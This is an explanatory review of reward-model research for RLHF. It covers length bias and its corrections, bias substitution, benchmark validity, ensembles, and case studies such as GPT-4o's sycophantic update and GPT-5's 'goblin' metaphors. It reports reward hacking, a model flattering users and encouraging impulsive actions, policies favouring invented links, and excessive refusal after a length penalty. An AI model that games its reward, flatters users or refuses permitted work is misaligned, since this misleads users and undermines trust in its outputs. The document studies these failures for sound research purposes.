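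The length-only reward, 1 − |length/L − 1|, ignores content and is highest when the answer has the target length L. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on a learned reward model. *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated judges, which compared the answers, may favor long ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest answers didn't win most often. On web questions, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to get longer by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on web questions and 51% on conversation.

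The training data were only slightly skewed toward longer answers. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of the web comparisons, 60% of the technical ones and 63% of the conversations. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons through training and found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most of them. The confident predictions, including most of the mistaken ones, tended to favor the longer answer, probably because length was the easiest pattern in the data to learn.

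### What length corrections achieved

Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections, and none worked everywhere. One removed comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On technical questions, the resulting policy wrote an average of 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and was preferred to the ordinary policy 57% of the time. On web questions, the same correction cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On conversation, the correlation with length barely fell, and the policy was preferred to the ordinary one only 44% of the time.

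Current reward models depend much less on length than earlier ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* measured the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt and found values between −0.06 and 0.13 for four recent models on general instructions. The prompts and policies differ from those of 2023, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The researchers also tested two published corrections on these four models and the older DeBERTa model.

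One correction, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. This cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 on general instructions and from 0.08 to 0.10 on mathematics. After the correction, four of the five models favored shorter answers on general instructions, and all five favored longer ones on mathematics. One model's best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

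The other correction, which Fein and colleagues published in 2026, uses long and short answers to the same prompt to estimate which direction in the reward model's internal state represents length, then removes that direction. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on general instructions. Answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it for four of the models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the win rate for the fifth was 46.2%. A correction can therefore help if it targets the comparisons that selection makes, but the gains are small and not guaranteed.

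Evidence also suggests that length corrections can remove detail people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### When another trait takes over

A length correction can shorten answers without improving the policy, because other flaws in the reward model remain. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how correcting for one unwanted trait redirects optimization toward others correlated with it. The researchers classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check how real quality changed and whether any other unwanted trait shifted.

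| Real quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also have a label for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. For instance, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human judgments but fail when fitted to a language model's judgments.

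To produce a substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting with four random seeds. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and trivia questions for which they also had to state their confidence.

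| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

Training without a length penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline. The researchers classify the 8-point result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. They reason that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty favors confident wording even more.

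The fall in accuracy is better supported than the explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the 8-point penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favored confidence in these policies' answers. If it didn't, "overcorrection" would be a better label.

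The penalty was also severe, since an 8-point lead under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to an almost certain preference. With a 4-point penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the noise, and even with 8 points the 95% interval for trivia accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one reward model, one starting policy and one set of training prompts.

A 2025 study described in *Reward Bias Substitution* provides some evidence from other models. Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty to three policies with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. They showed this with examples but didn't measure whether the penalty increased refusals, so the refusals might have appeared without it.

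### Why a fixed test set can't tell the difference

The paper's main theoretical result is that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer. The proof is a small example in which each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured on standard scales, and only quality matters. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length from the sum.

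Let a be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and b the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and all three traits follow bell curves. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then shifts each trait's average by that trait's covariance with the reward, divided by β. The length term contributes a/β to average confidence and b/β to average quality, so removing it changes these averages by −a/β and −b/β. The table uses β = 1 and illustrative correlations.

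| a | b | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting policy differs between rows. The test set, reward model and correction are the same, so the benchmark scores are too. Adding more traits or harder questions wouldn't help, because the test set still wouldn't measure how the traits occur together in the answers of the policy that will be trained.

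The proof holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they came from the starting policy, a tester who knew β could weight each answer by exp(r/β) and estimate what training would do. This estimate, like Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting, becomes unreliable when the policy moves far from its starting point.

The quality and traits of the optimized policies' answers define the outcomes, so a test that compares those answers can tell the outcomes apart. The developer optimizes once against the original reward and once against the corrected one, by best-of-n or a short training run, then compares the answers on quality and traits. Measuring real quality is still difficult, and the test can only detect substitution among the traits on its list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want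 to hear), and using at least two different starting policies. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve reported better answers from the optimized policy but didn't check the full list of other traits.

### Anthropic's split-data test

The split-data test described earlier comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In this test, a policy trains against one of two reward models built from separate halves of the data. The team ran it at Anthropic with reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones held up better. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

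This test misses errors that both reward models share, and Bai and colleagues' own data contain a likely example. They report that the people comparing answers often preferred ones with web links that didn't work. Two reward models trained on such choices could both learn to favor invented links, and a policy could then fill its answers with them without the two models' scores diverging.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They trace this to how they collected the data. For conversations about harm, people had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The policy's harmlessness scores ended up at the top edge of the range in the training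 data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues later saw formulaic answers in their experiments too.

### Collecting new comparisons for each policy

If reward models fail where they have little data, developers can collect more data there. About once a week, Bai and colleagues had people compare answers from their newest policies, added the comparisons to the dataset, and trained new reward models and policies. They used several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a single policy's answers less varied.

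To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons, all of answers from the original models. The other used an equal mix of those, comparisons of best-of-n answers, and comparisons of answers from newer policies. People clearly preferred the second policy. The researchers caution, though, that the people comparing answers probably got better at it during the project, which may also have made the newer comparisons better.

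New comparisons are also harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the original models, 70% of those involving best-of-n answers and 67% of those from the newest policies. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between two good answers, so the falling accuracy need not mean that the reward model was getting worse.

Meta followed a similar procedure for its 2023 chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward model was meant to learn people's preferences among Llama 2-Chat's own answers, not among answers from any model. Meta therefore used each new batch of comparisons to improve the reward model, which then helped train the next of five successive policies. The report's accuracy figures support collecting comparisons of the policy's own answers. When judging which of two Llama 2-Chat answers was more helpful, Meta's reward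 model agreed with people 63.2% of the time. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model agreed only 53.8% of the time, although it reached 71.7% on summaries. Meta's 63.2% looks low because many pairs were nearly tied. When people had called one answer significantly better, its model agreed with them 80.7% of the time.

Meta also scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that the main model's scores were drifting away from human preferences. This is weaker evidence than the split-data test, because the main reward model had also trained on public comparisons and the two could easily share errors. *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this drift. People found some problems only by reading the answers. The third policy had become worse at rhyming in poems, apparently because it had trained only on answers from the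 previous policy. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this.

Old comparisons can also be worth discarding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using only recent batches for DPO on the part of Llama 3 that handles images, and dropping batches from sufficiently different policies, for example after the underlying model changed.

A more recent system at Meta combines several of these precautions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They collect comparisons from each deployed version and drop pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis. To make reward hacking easier to spot, they evaluate policies with the reward model used in training and a second one that reads both answers together. Seven of the eight versions they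 tested on the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. But engagement, the company's goal, isn't the same as the quality of the answers. Nie and colleagues also found that user signals, such as emoji reactions, stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used just two of these signals, and only to select training examples.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

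OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update also included changes to the model's memory and newer data, the account can't show how much the thumbs reward contributed, but it is good evidence that a widely used model became sycophantic after a change in its rewards.

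OpenAI's fixed evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to revealing where the feedback was misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were positive. It now regards that as the wrong decision and says it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release.

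A more accurate reward model wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. If users do give more thumbs-up to flattery, a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reward flattery too. The error would then be in the choice of what to predict, and collecting fresh ratings for each new policy wouldn't correct it.

### Goblins in GPT-5

A case from 2026 is less harmful and much better documented. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's release. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response for other users.

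OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This evidence is more direct than in the GPT-4o case because it links the habit to one reward. It isn't a controlled experiment, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that reward. The company also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons or from a language model following instructions.

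The habit of using playful metaphors fits the earlier calculation about the KL penalty. Such metaphors are already quite likely before optimization, so a slight preference in the reward is enough to make them common.

Cases like these don't show how often rewards produce unwanted habits. OpenAI found this one because users and employees noticed an odd word that was easy to count. A gradual increase in confident wording would be much harder to spot, and companies don't have to publish the problems they find.

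The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over to those answers during reinforcement learning, and that reusing the model's answers as training examples then reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction for its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

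## Whether benchmark scores predict how a reward model fares under optimization

Before training a policy, a developer has to choose a reward model. Public benchmarks rank dozens of reward models by accuracy, but the ranking helps with this choice only if the reward models near the top also produce better policies. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used benchmark, uses pairs of answers with subtle but checkable differences, such as a bug in one answer's code.

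### A loose correlation

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the attainable improvement the proxy delivered:

(gold score after optimizing against the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing against the gold model − starting gold score).

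A proxy's accuracy on the RewardBench questions had a correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy explained a little over half of the variation in the first case and about 40% in the second. This was a favorable test for accuracy because the reward models differed only in the number of wrong labels they had learned from, while reward models from different developers differ in many other ways.

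Accuracy would be enough if a proxy's errors were independent noise and both the noise and the gold scores followed bell curves. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically for this case, but it also has a simple exact form. If a share s of any gain in the proxy score is real, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

About 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. Noise of this kind never makes the gold score fall. In the experiments, however, the score fell for nearly all proxies when one reward model served as gold and hardly fell for any when another did, even where the proxies were about equally accurate. The errors must therefore have had some structure that accuracy doesn't measure.

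### A test with human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine leading reward models by having people judge policies trained with them. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The copies and unmodified models received 12,190 votes in total.

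The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original language model. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the original. One of these was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment. Each rating was uncertain by about 10 points either way, so these four reward models probably did no harm, but they brought no measurable benefit.

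Among the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. Frick and colleagues had picked the models from the top of that benchmark, so the scores covered a narrow range. RewardBench could therefore still separate good reward models from bad ones, even if it fails to rank the best.

Accuracy on a different set of comparisons, 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, was a much better predictor. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the final ratings. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried many measures before finding the best ones. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website. The result is good evidence for testing a reward model on the kinds of prompts and judgments it will face, but it doesn't show that human votes from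 one source predict success elsewhere.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give different rankings

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with results on a larger scale. Most questions in the benchmark have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that reward models have trained on them.

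The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a version of Tulu 3 that had not yet had preference training. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, averaged over seven standard tests.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The table shows five of them. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

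| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, familiar prompts, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu 3, familiar prompts, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 3, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Tulu 3, unfamiliar prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing answers but improved the PPO policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1. The researchers deliberately trained three of the seventeen reward models on reversed labels. Across the other fourteen, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. The older RewardBench and *RM-Bench* show a similar pattern on the same reward models.

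Malik and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of mismatch. Three of the fourteen reward models started from a different language model than the policy did, and two had trained on different prompts than PPO used. All five scored well on the benchmark but did worse than the rest in PPO. The other nine had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results barely differed, ranging from 59.5 to 60.7.

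The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the first mismatch is thin. The three reward models all started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pretrained base with the Tulu policy, so a difference in later training alone would have to cause the problem. The researchers also trained only Tulu policies. If the same three reward models had worked well for a Llama Instruct policy, the mismatch would be a much more convincing cause. Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint across several runs, so the figures show how good a policy can get but not how soon it declines.

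Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than use the high-scoring model itself.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

An October 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compares two kinds of generative reward model, or judge, on short stories. One kind gives its verdict immediately, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The experiment had four stages:

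1. The researchers fine-tuned a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge labeled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on these labels.
3. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained by online DPO. A policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the verdict unless the two orders canceled out.
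4. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the direct judges did. But policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of direct judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
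|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer the direct judge's policy about two times in three. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run, and a second run might have given a different gap.

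A comparison among reasoning judges alone supports the same conclusion. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train policies. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

The reasoning judges' policies also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the direct judges' policies. In a separate set of ratings, a policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the rating at step 450 was 577, but that is still far below the peak. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 on that judge's own scale.

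With the same reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest were still near their best at the end of training, while the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected the peak, but they measured distance in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may move further in each step.

Direct judges improved with size even when they were larger than the policy. In a fitted curve, each doubling in size is associated with about 136 more Elo points. Size helped reasoning judges less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

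Either the reasoning or the training method could have made the reasoning judges' verdicts less reliable on new stories. The researchers trained the direct judges by supervised fine-tuning on the right verdicts, and the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewards any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. Training a reasoning judge by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations would have made the methods more alike, but the one such judge they tried was only 64.7% accurate.

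The gold judge is another weakness. It was trained on human-written stories, so its 79% agreement with votes is weak evidence of how well it rates stories from an optimized policy. It is also a direct judge, so it may favor the same stories as the small direct judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A person reading several of them would notice the repetition, but the gold judge can't detect it because it is shown only two stories at a time.

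To check the result, the researchers had a different learned judge compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each kind. It chose the story from the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (95% interval, 42% to 63%). In this study, then, accuracy on fixed stories did not predict the gold judge's ratings after training, but there is little evidence that people would prefer the stories from policies trained by direct judges.

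### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor guide

Part of the problem is that a benchmark averages over many answers the policy would never write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a reward model's training data came from the policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM served as the gold model. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance by pushing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. Reward variance is the variance of the scores among the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

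| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold scores pushed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold model itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The third reward model does much better than the first on UltraFeedback's answers, but more than seven points worse on the answers it has to score during training. The researchers found that reward models with this combination were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

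Testing reward models on the policy's own answers doesn't completely solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from their starting policy, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, but the generative study shows that in online DPO, errors on different pairs can affect training differently. Let Δ be the amount training has raised the log-probability of the better answer, minus the amount it has raised that of the worse one. If the judge reverses the label, the gradient changes by β∇Δ, where β is the strength of DPO's KL constraint and ∇Δ depends on the pair. Two judges with the same number of errors can therefore move a policy in different directions. Errors on unrelated pairs may largely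 cancel, while errors that all favor the same habit add up.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes accuracy and similar measures for counting every departure from the true reward as harmful. Razin and colleagues give an extreme example of a helpful error, in which a reward model scores one good answer far above the others but ranks nearly all the rest wrongly. Its accuracy is close to zero, yet a policy trained against it quickly learns to give the good answer.

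The spread of the scores matters because reinforcement learning uses their size as well as their order. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer y, a training step without a KL penalty changes that number in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt. Take two equally likely answers. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the change is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the better one. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so learning starts fifty times more slowly even though both reward models rank the answers correctly.

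Razin and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary language models. The time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or gold, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance for the starting policy. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

Multiplying every score by fifty would also speed up learning in the example, so the researchers first put all reward models on a common scale. On that scale, reward variance shows how well a reward model separates the answers a given policy is likely to write, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and barely improve another. This result is consistent with the benefit of Hong and colleagues' penalty, because the penalty can shrink the sum of two scores without changing the difference between them.

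In the experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's answers and −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The experiment included only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlations are due in large part to the perfectly accurate, low-variance one, which the researchers had designed so that a policy would learn from it slowly.

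Early in training, optimizing some proxies raised the gold score faster than optimizing the gold model did. With longer training, the gold scores from these proxies leveled off sooner and could decline. High reward variance therefore speeds up learning, but if the reward model is inaccurate, the policy learns the wrong things just as fast. One small public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training on it raised its own score the most, without a matching rise in the gold score.

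Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why *RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

### Tests that predict better

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark design that would predict overoptimization. They worked mainly with mathematics problems, where a correct answer can replace the learned gold model. For each of 14 public reward models, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results and calculated the degree of overoptimization,

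γ = (area between the gold and proxy curves) / (area under the gold curve),

up to n = 1,024. It is 0 when the curves coincide and grows as they separate. Reward models with a low γ gave better results in both best-of-n and PPO, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the PPO results. But measuring it takes more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so the researchers tried to estimate it with a cheaper test.

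They compared 16 designs on the same problems. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explained for two policies, with correctness as the gold reward.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | MetaMATH policy | Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 3% | 1% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 18% | 12% |
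| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 82% | 60% |
| Three styles by GPT-4o | Three styles by GPT-4o | Average of nine pairs | 41% | 32% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine pairs | 89% | 71% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All nine pairs must be right | 94% | 84% |

The first row is RewardBench's design for mathematics, and the fourth is *RM-Bench*'s. RewardBench's correct and wrong answers differ in length as well as in the format that *reWordBench* swaps, and the difference in length partly explains RewardBench's poor result. The human solutions average 219 tokens and often skip steps, while GPT-4o's versions of them average 407.

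Using answers from a variety of models helped most. Rewriting one answer in three styles provides just as many comparisons, but the rewritten answers share much of the same reasoning, so they test for fewer of the errors a reward model might make.

The design that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. Some designs that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues suggest that requiring a reward model to get every pair right suits best-of-n, where one overrated answer can win, but is too strict for PPO, which depends more on a steady signal. They warn against designing a benchmark just to match γ. However, the PPO experiments used no more than ten reward models per policy, so the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance.

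The researchers also tested their approach on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. In both areas, it predicted results better than the two older benchmarks did. On safety, higher *RM-Bench* scores were even associated with less appropriate behavior, but this comparison used only 200 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from additional answers. Using five per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the results from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Comparisons between middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-n results, while comparisons between very good and middling ones best predicted PPO results, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-quality answers. Expected calibration error predicted the results poorly, with correlations of only 0.17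 and 0.06.

The prompts should also match the intended use. In the best-of-n experiments, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. The advantage of matching prompts disappeared with PPO, perhaps because training on one subject also changes the policy's answers on others.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted human ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, even if the reward model does well in the others. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of how researchers test reward models, cites this as a reason to build leaderboards designed to find failures instead of averaging scores.

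## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Developers can't reliably tell from benchmarks which reward model will hold up under optimization, so they may prefer not to depend on a single one. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models using a fixed rule, and the policy trains on the combined score. Developers hope that an answer that exploits an error in one model will get ordinary scores from the others.

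### Rules for combining the scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give an answer, and m their mean. Four rules are common:

- mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- median: the middle score
- minimum: the lowest score
- penalized mean: m − λ · [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²]/k

The bracket divided by k is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how heavily to penalize disagreement. Some researchers instead subtract the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the invented example below, which uses λ = 0.5 for the penalized mean, five reward models score four answers to the same prompt, and each rule picks a different answer (in bold).

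| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | **2.4** | 1 | 1 | −1.52 |
| B | −2, −2, 3, 3, 3 | 1.0 | **3** | −2 | −2.00 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.50 |
| D | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | **1.72** |

Answer A wins under the mean because one member greatly overrates it. Averaging over five models divides that error by five, but a policy that can keep increasing the error can still raise its reward this way. The median ignores the outlier, but it also ignores the two members that give B low scores. The minimum protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one member scores it correctly, but no rule helps if all five overrate the same answer.

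The penalized mean depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred, so D would score 18 − 8 = 10 and C would win with 15. Subtracting one standard deviation avoids this problem, and here it would pick C on either scale.

The choice of rule often matters less than the example suggests. If the members' errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. So when members disagree equally about every answer, taking the minimum lowers all the scores by about the same amount and has little systematic effect on their ranking. Cautious rules such as this one help when members disagree more about bad answers than about good ones.

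A mathematical argument also supports averaging. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that exactly solves the training objective with a KL penalty. They prove that the gold reward it loses by using a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's typical error on the starting policy's answers. If n reward models come from independent training runs and their errors cancel on average, the typical error of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging four models would halve the bound.

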